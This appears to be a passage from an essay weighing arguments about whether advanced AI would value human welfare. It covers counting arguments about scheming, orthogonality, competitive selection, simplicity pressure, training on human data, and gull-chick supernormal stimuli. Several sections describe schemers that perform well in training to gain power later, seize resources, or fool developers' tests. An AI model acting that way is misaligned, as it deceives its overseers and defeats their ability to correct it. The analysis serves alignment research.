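Carlsmith's report also contains the counting argument that Belrose and Pope set out to refute. The argument is about scheming, a narrower subject than indifference to humanity. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as a way to get power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during a training session. To do well without scheming, it has to want gold coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long run, because doing well now may help it get the power to obtain more of them later. Counted this way, more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

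Carlsmith counts only the systems that training would reward, which is better than counting all possible values. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but that doesn't make cars hard to build, because nobody arranges the parts at random. Carlsmith still rejects the strict form of the counting argument, because training may favour one whole class of systems over another. He compares this to a man choosing a restaurant. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the man may go to a Mexican one because he prefers the food.

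Carlsmith does accept a looser form, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". Many different goals would lead to scheming, so without a good reason to think that training avoids it, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal". An AI could also play along in training to win pay rises for the staff who built it, but he gives that possibility much less weight because so few goals lead to it.

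Belrose and Pope respond with a parody, which argues that training should nearly always produce a network that memorises its training examples. A network that does well on new problems must follow a fairly specific rule, while a memorising network can do anything on other problems, so there are far more memorising networks.

They work this out for a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right. The software they tried could not calculate what share of these get even half of the other problems right, because the number was too small. But networks trained on this task do generalise. Wider networks, which can represent more bad rules, usually generalise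 better than narrow ones.

The scale of the failure is easier to see in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out addition from all the possible assignments takes about 1.4 billion bits, and the 992 training answers supply about 14,000 of them. In a network that learns to add, inductive bias has to supply nearly all the rest.

Bad networks also exist, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some on purpose by rewarding networks for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of good networks, but ordinary training still found a good one. In one demonstration, that network classified 98.5 per cent of new examples correctly.

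### Counting by length of description

In the online discussion of the essay, Carlsmith replied that it might have been reasonable to give memorising a high probability before anyone had evidence about how networks generalise. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob went golfing last week. Counting venues would have suggested that he went to the cinema, but that wrong guess hardly shows that he will avoid the city's thousand Chinese restaurants tonight. Carlsmith also asked what his critics would use instead of the principle of indifference. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer, and you know nothing else, it seems right to give each of them about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer.

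Belrose replied that a good detective would use whatever evidence there was, such as the ages and sexes of typical murderers. Giving each person equal probability can still be a sensible starting point, because a detective cares about convicting the right person and sparing the others, so people are the natural units. The space of possible values has no such natural units. Her reply is compatible with Carlsmith's modest conclusion that one shouldn't rule out scheming in advance, but it doesn't support calling human-friendly values "vanishingly unlikely" by counting possible values.

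The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised a more technical objection. The parody counts each rule once, but a computer can carry out a simple rule in many more ways than a complicated one. Suppose a program has one megabyte of memory, which is 8 million bits. A table that memorises the training data fills half of it and leaves 4 million bits that can have any value, so there are 2^4,000,000 such programs. A short general rule that fills one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free. Programs with the short rule therefore outnumber the memorising ones by 2^3,992,000 to one. If all programs are equally likely, we should expect networks to generalise, so the parody fails.

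Giving more weight to goals with short descriptions doesn't obviously favor human-friendly values. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay imagined a program that contains the words "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory. This program is shorter to specify than "the goal is helpfulness", and the goal it produces might concern almost anything, such as aardvarks or abacuses. On this view, favoring short descriptions leads to the same conclusion as counting goals.

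Another participant asked why the number of possible values still matters once they are weighted by simplicity. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that the true figure is close to 60 per cent. The first side answered that one multiplies each number by its probability, and that on every measure they could reasonably define, most goals would differ from human values. But nobody had derived image recognition or speech synthesis from the theory of neural networks either, and both work. Chatbots also follow instructions in languages that hardly appear in their instruction training. If the argument ruled out friendly values, it should also have ruled out some of these successes.

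Belrose and Pope answered that a measure favouring short descriptions is no longer indifferent, since it assumes that shorter programs are more likely. They added that its results depend on the language used for the descriptions, which Carlsmith accepts as a problem. They also saw no reason to expect results about idealised computers to hold for neural networks.

Some of the critics' opponents said that no serious version of the argument had assumed an even spread, because earlier writers had discussed the complexity of goals. The critics pointed to a talk in which Hubinger asked how many models belong to each class and remarked that deceptive ones "can care about anything". He also estimated complexity. But you can infer a class's probability from the number of its members only if the members are about equally likely, so his argument relied partly on an even spread. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments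 and AI*, also quotes an older passage on the orthogonality thesis about a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function". The passage is probably right that such a system would do nothing we would find worthwhile, but it doesn't follow that a trained system would behave the same way.

### Do most measures agree?

In May 2026, participants on the online forum LessWrong argued over whether Bertrand's problem undermines counting arguments about AI. One of them compared choosing a measure to choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa, although Africa is about 14 times larger. Similarly, describing a future AI only by its goals simplifies something complicated, and may badly distort the relative sizes of the sets of possibilities being counted. The participant still thought that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the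 count is from how developers train these systems.

An opponent replied that this only moves the problem from values to measures. Perhaps no measure is correct, but nearly all of them give human-friendly minds a small share unless somebody writes a lot of specific information into the measure. The opponent asked whether, just because nobody knows the right measure, anyone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime cat-girls. Nobody would, because cat-girls are a very specific thing to want, as is human flourishing.

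The obvious weakness is that saying "nearly all measures" have some property requires a way to weigh measures against each other, so Bertrand's problem starts again. The exception introduced by "unless" is a more serious weakness, because developers do put a great deal of specific information into an AI, including most of what humans have written and many judgements about which answers people prefer. The first participant gave the example of legs. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs, but legs are common on Earth because natural selection favoured them.

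The cat-girl example still shows that human-friendly values won't appear through ignorance alone, so something in training has to favour them. The opponent seemed to accept that training might do this. For a network with random settings, the opponent put the odds against a friendly superintelligence at 10^9999 to one, but guessed that they were about even after training on human text and further adjustment by developers. These numbers were invented for illustration, but they show that an extreme starting point can matter very little.

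### Twenty bits

You update odds by multiplying them by a factor that measures how strongly new information favours one possibility over the other. If the odds against human-friendly values start at a million to one, training must favour those values over all the rest by a factor of a million to make the odds even. A million is about 2^20, so this takes about 20 bits of information. The table gives the same calculation for other starting odds.

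| Starting odds against friendly values | Bits needed for even odds | Bits needed for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand to one | 10 | 17 |
| A million to one | 20 | 27 |
| 2^100 to one | 100 | 107 |
| 10^9999 to one | 33,216 | 33,223 |

Twenty bits is very little. Picking one word from a dictionary of 500,000 takes 19. Carlsmith makes the same point with odds of 2^100 to one in favour of schemers, a figure he says he made up. If a single step of gradient descent can halve those odds, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome them, and he understands that training a model with over a trillion parameters may take more than a million steps. The difference between starting odds of a thousand to one and 2^100 to one against friendly values is therefore about 90 bits, which might be a trivial part of training.

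However, the bits have to distinguish friendly values from unfriendly ones. If a friendly system always passes a test and an unfriendly one passes half the time, each pass is worth one bit, so 20 independent passes supply the factor of a million. If the unfriendly system passes 99 times in 100, about 1,375 passes are needed. If it always passes, no number of passes changes the odds. A training run with a trillion examples could therefore make a system very capable without supplying any bits in favour of friendly values.

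This is a real possibility for a system that understands its situation. If it aims to gain power later, it has a reason to give the answers its developers want now, whatever its final goal is. A simpler system has no such plan, but its behaviour may still be ambiguous, as in the story of the AI that paints a barn. Having it paint a thousand more barns while the owner watches would not show whether it has a drive for red barns or for approving looks. The developers would learn more by having it paint when the owner is away, or when bad work would please the owner, because the two drives then lead to different actions and training can reward the right one.

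Developers can create many situations of this kind, and sometimes a few are enough, as when researchers moved the coin in a small share of a video game's training levels. For a superintelligence, the most informative situation is one in which it really could take the world's resources for itself. Developers can't safely create that situation and then correct the system if it chooses wrongly. They can imitate it, but an imitation supplies bits only if an unfriendly system would behave differently from a friendly one. Tools that read a network's drives from its internal workings could supply bits even if behaviour didn't differ, provided the tools were reliable.

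Inductive bias could also supply the factor. It can be very powerful, since the addition network learned addition even though an enormous number of wrong rules fit all 992 training answers equally well. The same could happen with values if a drive to help people were easier to learn than a drive to look helpful. Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a large model's capacity. Since a capable system will need that concept to understand people anyway, making honesty one of its aims might take very little extra capacity. But the system will also need the concept of a satisfied customer, and making that an aim might take just as little.

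For addition, the rule people wanted was also the one that best explained the data, and they could check it on new sums. With values, a proxy may explain the data as well as the intended target does, or better. When raters make mistakes, a system that aims at what raters will approve gets higher scores than one that aims at what is good for them. In those cases, training shifts probability toward the drive for approval and away from the intended one.

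It is also easy to count inductive bias twice. If the million-to-one odds come from a list of goals, the bias of training still has to be added and may overturn the result. If the odds already include everything known about what networks learn easily, only information that separates friendly from unfriendly systems can change them. People who quote long odds against human-friendly values seldom say which kind they mean.

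### How much of the argument is a count

Gyges thinks the core of MIRI's case has always been a counting argument, and compares it with a creationist one. Creationists calculate that almost no sequence of amino acids makes a working protein and conclude that proteins could not have arisen without a designer. The calculation leaves out natural selection, which keeps small improvements and builds on them. Gyges sees the same mistake in this line from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create".

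That line is mainly about what an AI with given drives would do, not how training selects those drives. Such an AI would search for the best object it could make rather than draw one at random, and this selection strengthens this part of the argument. The symmetry example needs only one object that satisfies the AI's drives better than a human body does, whatever share of all possible objects would do so. The results on scarcity and heavy-tailed error also don't depend on all possible drives being equally likely.

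The argument needs probabilities at an earlier step, where training leaves the system with drives that aren't about human welfare and no other reason to give weight to people. The barn story gives a mechanism, since a wrong drive can survive training if it produces the right behaviour. But it doesn't show how often this would happen, and we can't infer that from the number of such drives without a probability measure over possible drives.

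But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to assume that probability is spread evenly over possible values. A system is far more likely to learn to value the proxies they give as examples, such as a user's thumbs-up or the owner's approving looks, than a shape nobody has thought of. Evidence that training often makes systems value proxies would support this version of the argument even if every counting argument failed.

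The failure of a counting argument doesn't make the opposite conclusion likely either. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parody can't support a figure that low, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to expect its absence. For that they rely on separate claims about training, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. If that claim is right, it counts against scheming, but a system can be indifferent to humanity without scheming. An AI that had learned to value approving looks, for example, would have no need to hide anything until it found a better way to get them.

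## Theory: what would make some values likelier than others

If counting possible values can't show that an AI will be indifferent to people, we need to ask what would shape its values. Critics of the other-stimuli argument have proposed several influences, including intelligence itself, competition between agents, the wishes of developers and the human writing that AIs learn from. Any of these would make some values far more probable than others. But the distribution argument also needs the more probable values to leave room for people, and several of the proposed influences favour values that don't.

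### From "possible" to "likely"

People often argue that such forces don't exist because any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) argues that people who use the thesis this way switch between three claims. The weakest is that almost any pairing of intelligence and motive is possible in theory. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The strongest is that intelligence and motives are almost independent, so a superintelligence would almost certainly be incompatible with us. Cooper objects that arguments for the weakest claim have almost no bearing on the other two.

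The name "orthogonality thesis" makes it easier to mistake a claim about what is possible for one about what is likely, because many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". When Cooper polled people on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have given them a hint. Cooper also quotes Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, presenting the lottery reasoning as an account of the orthogonality thesis.

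Defenders answer that the thesis concerns which designs are possible and was never a forecast. Yudkowsky's strong form adds only that an agent with a strange goal need not be any more complicated or twisted than the goal itself requires. When critics revived the dispute in 2026, one defender said that of course some goals are likelier than others to emerge from a competitive process, and that the thesis doesn't deny this. Another said, by way of comparison, that height and weight could be unrelated among all possible creatures and still be closely related among human athletes.

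This defence saves the thesis, but the thesis can then no longer serve as evidence about what AIs will probably want. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* shows how easily the readings are confused. He concludes that without a special effort the first superintelligence may want something like the digits of pi, based on the thesis and his view that simple goals are easier to build in. Belrose reads this argument as an inference from possibility to probability, though the view about simple goals is a separate premise. Belrose doubts that premise for systems that learn, because a goal is hard to instil when little of the available training data is relevant to it.

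### Intelligence itself

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, argued over whether possibility "in principle" matters. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AI with general human-level intelligence, thought it didn't, and proposed an "interdependency thesis" in place of orthogonality. It holds that in the actual world intelligence and final goals depend on each other in subtle ways, so each level of intelligence has its own probability distribution over goals. He argued that calculating pi needs no superintelligence, and that one built for that purpose and connected to the real world would very likely end up with some less idiotic goal.

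Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI, asked why an intelligent system would decide that its goal was stupid and change it. An agent that wants to produce digits of pi has a reason to keep that goal, because it can see that it would produce fewer digits without it. Goertzel replied that a superhuman mind might not usefully count as optimising anything, just as a dog might regard a human as an "eating and mating power", which is partly accurate but misses most of what humans do. A reader of the exchange added that pi is a poor example of a goal too dull for a clever mind, because people already devote years to inventing algorithms for it, building special computers and proving theorems about it.

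The interdependency thesis is plausible, but on its own it doesn't specify which goals go with which levels of intelligence. In 2025 Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, supplied some of the missing detail in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that a mind picked at random would have almost no chance of caring about humans, but thinks that picking one at random would be a bizarre and difficult thing to do. People will instead make "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He also expects a mind that improves itself to become more nuanced and less single-minded, and he notes that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. (Mammals also nurse their young, which may explain their warmth better than intelligence does.)

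Goertzel admits that nothing can guarantee a good outcome. Part of his hope rests on Hyperon, a system his team is designing for self-understanding and moral agency, because he believes language models lack the structure needed for human-level intelligence. That part of his case doesn't apply to systems that companies train by gradient descent. As one of his readers pointed out, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies".

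Loosemore argues more specifically that a superintelligence would notice a contradiction in a foolish goal and repair itself. His main example is a MIRI scenario in which an AI programmed to maximise human happiness horrifies its programmers by rewiring people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. According to Loosemore, a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. It should therefore take the programmers' horror as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself.

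Loosemore predicts that such a system would turn itself into a different kind of mind that satisfies many weak constraints at once and has no single goal statement that could be wrong. He counts humans as minds of this kind, so about seven billion existed when he wrote in 2014. Nobody had then built a generally intelligent machine of the rigid, logical kind that he thinks the frightening scenarios assume.

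Loosemore's objection has force against a system that is trying to do what its programmers meant and has misunderstood them, because that system ought to doubt its own interpretation. But a system with a drive towards squiggles hasn't made that mistake. It can accept that any of its beliefs might be false, including those about how to make squiggles, and still have no reason to want something else. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard, which Loosemore quotes, was that people picture a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads the code and overrules it because its own motives are better. Loosemore's preferred design also resembles a neural network more than a logic engine, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect stray drives to appear in neural networks.

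#### Moral truth

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so they have a reason to think that a goal itself could be a mistake. If they are right, a mind clever enough to discover mathematical facts might also discover moral facts, and a fully rational mind might then act on them.

Supporters of this argument often use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He seems irrational, although he has made no factual mistake, and an AI that devotes a galaxy to squiggles might be irrational in the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related point about an AI that masters human moral philosophy to deceive people.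 He thinks the AI might never use this learning to question its own directive, but he doesn't think this is obvious.

But Parfit's example is a problem for the argument. The man already knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label and how much the operation will hurt. More intelligence would give him better information and plans, but he lacks neither. One critic compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each perfectly coherent. Reasoning moves a mind towards a nearby centre, but nothing marks out the true one, so where a mind ends up depends on where it began.

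Even if a superintelligence found the moral truth and acted on it, people might not survive. The truth might be that only pleasure matters and that human bodies are a poor way of producing it. One blogger, who defends the realist argument and gives the orthogonality thesis only about even odds, accepts that we should be killed if killing us would be objectively good.

#### Obliqueness

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the idea that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. She calls her position the obliqueness thesis. She thinks minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that change with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Some artificial systems do divide this way. *Orthogonality is expensive* gives the example of planning algorithms whose world model and planner are separate components, so that one could swap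 in a new goal while the system is running. Taylor thinks human brains don't work like this, and she doubts advanced AIs will.

One of Taylor's arguments starts from the fact that an agent maximising expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value it places on that outcome. Suppose Ann thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and values staying dry in the rain twice as much as having her hands free in the sun. Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine and values the two equally. For both of them, rain weighs twice as much as sunshine in the decision to carry an umbrella, so they always make the same choice. An observer couldn't tell from their choices which of them had the unusual beliefs and which the unusual values. Taylor concludes that if intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, it probably changes the agent's values too.

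Taylor also argues that a drive depends on the concepts an agent has. People in an office know what "paperclip" means, but a mind that describes the world in terms of fundamental physics would have to translate the word, and she knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this. So the drive may shift as the mind's understanding improves. She guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which would mean that intelligence largely determines values, but she says she isn't sure what question she is answering with this figure.

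Obliqueness makes it harder to believe an AI would keep a crude drive forever, but it offers people little reassurance. "Human" and "welfare" are everyday concepts too, and better understanding might change a drive to help people in the same way as a drive for paperclips. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, replied to Taylor that getting an AI to share our values matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values.

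### Selection among agents

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) follows the philosopher Nick Land in predicting that agents that improve themselves and compete with each other would end up with goals tied to intelligence itself, such as understanding more, becoming more capable and keeping options open. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep its idea of a paperclip coherent every time its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes that made it more adaptable, while competing with rivals that had to do neither.

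The usual answer is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and computing power as means to paperclips, so it can do whatever its rivals do for as long as they compete. The author grants this but doubts that the goal would survive long reflection and repeated surprises. The dispute is partly about how much of a burden it is to keep the goal, which nobody has measured. A mind able to run an economy might need almost no effort to remember what a paperclip is.

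Competition doesn't always reward intelligence either. One reader gave the example of ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well. If software agents can easily copy themselves and adopt each other's methods, the winners might be vast numbers of quick and varied agents that aren't very clever.

Competition might also stop if one system gained control early and prevented rivals from arising. Its goal would then have to survive only until that point. The author treats this as the crux and replies that permanent control would itself be a hard problem, since the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats that it couldn't fully model. That would give it a reason to stay intelligent, but not to give up its paperclips, since it could want intelligence in order to protect them.

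The essay explicitly makes no promise that a superintelligence would be compatible with humans, and it allows that one might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". An AI that valued intelligence for its own sake would want matter and energy for computers. An AI that set aside land and sunlight for people would be at a disadvantage to rivals that did not, so strong competition could remove a drive to protect people along with the drive for paperclips.

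A second argument from selection, also from 2026, is more hopeful. It distinguishes the goal an observer might ascribe to an organism, such as spreading its genes, from the goals the organism itself represents. A worm with 302 neurons can't want a job because it has no concept of one. Every agent is also smaller than the world it lives in, so some goals are always too complicated for it to represent. An agent's goals and its model of the world develop together, and both serve whatever the selection process rewards. This narrows the range of agents that training could plausibly produce, which the author considers good news for alignment.

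But by the same account, animals pursue workable proxies for reproduction, so the argument is compatible with the fear that AIs will pursue proxies too. One reader suggested that some environments would favour better values. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players meet many times, and each gains from a single betrayal but may lose by it in later rounds, so cooperation can become the best policy. This works because each player can punish the other for a betrayal, and people would have few ways to punish a superintelligence.

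### Simplicity

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out a case, which he didn't endorse, that increasing intelligence would lead towards squiggles. He wanted to restate Yudkowsky's ideas about misaligned goals in terms that made sense to him.

The case begins with the claim that intelligence depends on compression. A mind that recognises a cat can store one pattern in place of thousands of pixels, and a scientific law can summarise many observations. Ngo supposes that a more intelligent AI would represent everything more compactly, including its goals. The most compact goals would be ones it could evaluate separately in each small region of space and then add up. It could count squiggles in a region a few nanometres wide, but there is no such thing as the amount of freedom or justice in a region that small. Restrictions also make a goal more complicated. "As many squiggles as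 possible in this room" depends on what counts as a room, which is hard to define exactly. The simplest goals would therefore be to fill as much space as possible with some tiny pattern.

Ngo argues that a schemer would behave well in training whatever its goal was, so even one that wanted to make squiggles would avoid the low scores that making them would bring. Because its behaviour would depend very little on its goal, a general pressure towards simplicity could keep shrinking the goal without affecting its scores. He compares this to the reasoning of some hedonistic utilitarians, who reduce honesty, dignity and kindness to the single value of pleasure. The most extreme of them would like to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter is best at feeling pleasure.

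Readers objected that more intelligent minds seem to have more complicated goals. A dog's goals are more complicated than a paramecium's, and a human's are more complicated than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact grasp of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems they couldn't understand. Compression may shorten each goal while intelligence adds new ones. A mind can also translate a goal into better concepts without simplifying it, and a mind with plenty of memory has no need to simplify a goal it already wants to achieve. Ngo replied that goals and beliefs aren't fully separate, so pressure to simplify one probably affects the other. His view is close to Taylor's, but it leads him to a darker possibility.

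Ngo also asked a defender of the squiggle idea how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to value tiny squiggles above everything else. The defender gave odds of one to three, meaning that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on squiggles. The defender had never considered the question before that day and thought the estimate might be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 in either direction. If the odds could be off by a factor of 100, the probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 97 per cent. The defender also thought an AI's goals might turn out to be far more complicated than human ones.

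The other-stimuli argument does not depend on Ngo's case, since squiggles need not be small or simple. But if Ngo's case is right, it weakens the distribution argument, because capable agents would cluster tightly around values that do not involve people.

### Builders and markets

Developers want AI that people can use and control, and almost none want to wipe out the world. Cooper lists nine possible reasons to expect intelligent systems to have predictable motives, and thinks this may be the most important. If human-compatible motives are about as easy to build as any others, most AIs will have them because most developers want them. Cooper also suggests that copying human brains might prove the easiest route to general AI, that companies might build limited services instead of general optimisers, and that a system might be unable to model social life well without acquiring some real sense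 of responsibility. Cooper doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

In an older online discussion of Goertzel's views, one participant predicted that economic pressure would make AI systems cluster into two kinds, those that maximise profit and those with human-centred goals. The two overlap only partly, because customers will pay for an AI that flatters them or keeps them watching as well as for one that helps them. Goertzel similarly worries about systems designed to maximise one company's profit or one military's success.

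Commercial pressure also works mainly on what buyers and developers can observe. A company that caught its AI trying to seize power would have good reason not to sell it. But commercial pressure doesn't favour friendly values if an unfriendly AI behaves just as well. More fundamentally, developers' wishes affect the result only if their methods work. Cooper's suggestion assumes that good motives are not much harder to build than others, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

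Even so, Cooper thinks a strong tendency towards compatible motives in the short term could be enough, because if friendly systems came first and gained a decent lead, later paperclip maximisers would have very little hope of taking over.

### Human data

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may start them off in a small part of value-space. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this might happen. A model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to learn to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training then brings out and refines one character, the assistant that users talk to. Anthropic, which published the paper, offers this as a possible explanation of why current training tends to produce human-like AIs. If it is right, developers choose among characters learned from human writing, and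 very few of those characters want to fill the galaxy with squiggles.

The blogger John David Pressman (jdp, 2025) argues in *JDP Reviews IABIED* that, because AIs acquire human-like ideas, Yudkowsky and his allies are wrong to stake everything on "a vast space of minds that doesn't actually exist in practice". He cites growing evidence that different networks arrive at similar representations of the world. He also thinks developers have basically solved the problem of getting a machine to represent human values and act on them before it becomes superintelligent.

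Pressman doesn't conclude that people are safe. If a superintelligent planner searched for plans that a model of human judgement rated highly, it would run into extremal Goodhart, because a model with only human competence would rate some bad plans highly. The model would have to become superintelligent too, while remaining true to human values, and people don't know how their values apply to situations far outside their experience. He adds that the world corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs about physics, but not a drift in its values away from ours.

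Jeremy Gillen, who writes about AI alignment, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had only ever meant by the vast space of minds what their book describes. Pressman was sure they had meant more, but conceded that there is "a large space of output heads on top of the shared ontology". An output head is the final part of a network, which turns its internal concepts into outputs. In other words, many AIs could share the same human concepts but use them for very different purposes. He no longer thought it mattered much whether the minds were alien, because even very human-like ones could be dangerous if they contained superintelligent planners. Nina Panickssery thought Pressman had been too kind to the book. She complained that it reports a few odd failures but leaves out the many ways in which today's fairly general AIs don't pursue strange goals or maximise anything.

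Human data therefore makes it likely that an AI will have the concept of human welfare, and makes concern for welfare easier to instil. It also supplies many characters who pursue approval, profit or victory at other people's expense. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of good AI characters to the training data, which suggests that they don't trust ordinary human text to provide a good enough character. Still, most human characters care at least a little about other people. An AI that started out as one of them would already have a drive that it must lack for the other-stimuli argument to work.

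Whether that drive would last depends partly on what happens after training. The AI might go on reflecting, revising its basic concepts and competing with other AIs indefinitely, and there is no strong reason to expect any of these processes to favour people. If Muehlhauser is right that intelligent agents protect their goals, good initial values could have lasting effects, but an early mistake would last just as long. Good initial values would matter less if Taylor is right that values keep changing as understanding grows.

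| Force | When it would act | Values it makes likelier | Effect on human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human text | First stage of training | Those of human characters, good and bad | Favours |
| Developers' aims and market demand | Later training and release | Useful and controllable behaviour | Favours, where harm is visible |
| Pressure towards simple goals | Training and reflection | Large numbers of some small, simple thing | Disfavours |
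| Intelligence in general | As ability grows | Unspecified; more nuanced, according to Goertzel | Neutral |
| Noticing a foolish interpretation | As ability grows | What the programmers meant | Favours, if the AI already aims at that |
| Discovering moral truth | Reflection | Whatever is objectively good | Neutral, since the truth might not favour people |
| Changes in basic concepts | As understanding grows | Goals that survive translation | Neutral |
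| Competition between AIs | After release | Intelligence, options and resources | Disfavours, if protecting people is costly |

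## Biology: what animals and humans show about drives and their targets

Nobody can yet measure how strongly any of these forces would act on a superintelligence. But biologists know roughly what natural selection rewarded while animal and human drives developed, so we can check whether what best satisfies a drive is also what selection rewarded animals for seeking. The clearest cases are supernormal stimuli, artificial objects that trigger an animal's response more strongly than the natural object does.

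### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly different model heads and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks very little like a gull. It drew 26 per cent more pecks than a realistic plaster head, according to the newspaper Peninsula Clarion.

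Tinbergen also showed gull chicks yellow model bills with patches of different colours, and they pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. According to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red patch more often than the others. He adjusted the data but never ran the corrected experiment. Decades later, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran both versions in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). The chicks lost interest in red when it was shown more often, and it wasn't their favourite. Red came first when every model was shown equally often, so Tinbergen's correction was about right.

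*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) later tested the rod on a closely related species and found that the effect is real but varies in size. The chicks hatched in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. In one experiment, 31 chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds and a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times, a difference of 27 per cent. In a second experiment, with 22 chicks, the rod got twice as many pecks as the head. In a third, there was no significant difference, and the chicks pecked a lot at nearly everything.

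The second experiment also separated the rod's features by adding them to the model head one at a time.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Red rod with white stripes | 20.9 |
| Head with white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with a bill of double length | 11.1 |
| Head with a very thin bill | 10.5 |
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |

The stripes made the biggest difference and the red colour came next, while length and thinness did almost nothing on their own. Changing the wrong features could even reduce pecking. In the third experiment, a head with a long, thin, red bill but no stripes got 14.0 pecks, against 20.1 for the ordinary head. Thinner rods got more pecks only up to a point. Rods 3 millimetres thick got 18.6, compared with 15.7 for the thickest, at 12 millimetres, and 13.3 for the thinnest, at 1 millimetre.

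Biologists have found similar preferences in many other animals. Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, reports that Arctic tern chicks peck more at a red beak with a black tip than at a plain red one, which is what their parents have in the breeding season. Ross-Smith lists female widowbirds that prefer males with artificially lengthened tails, and female least auklets that prefer males with a crest, which males of their species don't have. She also lists herring gulls, which respond more strongly to eggs of certain sizes and colours than to normal ones. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends painted patterns on about two hundred fake eggs for his experiments, made others that were giant or square, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony.

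A supernormal stimulus is outside the range of what the animal's ancestors met, but it still resembles the natural object in the features that matter. It can be hard to tell which features those are. The rod has white stripes, which no gull has on its bill. Tinbergen thought that the stripes added contrast and that the rod resembled a parent's bill from below. Ross-Smith tested a model of the bill's underside and found that it did no better than the side view. She suggests that the rod may resemble the worms and small fish that chicks eat in their first days, but she couldn't rule out that it excites the chick's nervous system by accident. Nearly sixty years after Tinbergen published the result, biologists still didn't know why the chicks liked the rod.

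### Beetles and beer bottles

In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) described how they happened to see male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles in Western Australia, then put four bottles on open ground as a test. According to their results, quoted by the radio station KUNC (2013), two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted bottles, and none left until the researchers removed them. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* adds that ants were biting one male's genitals while a dead male lay about an inch from the same bottle.

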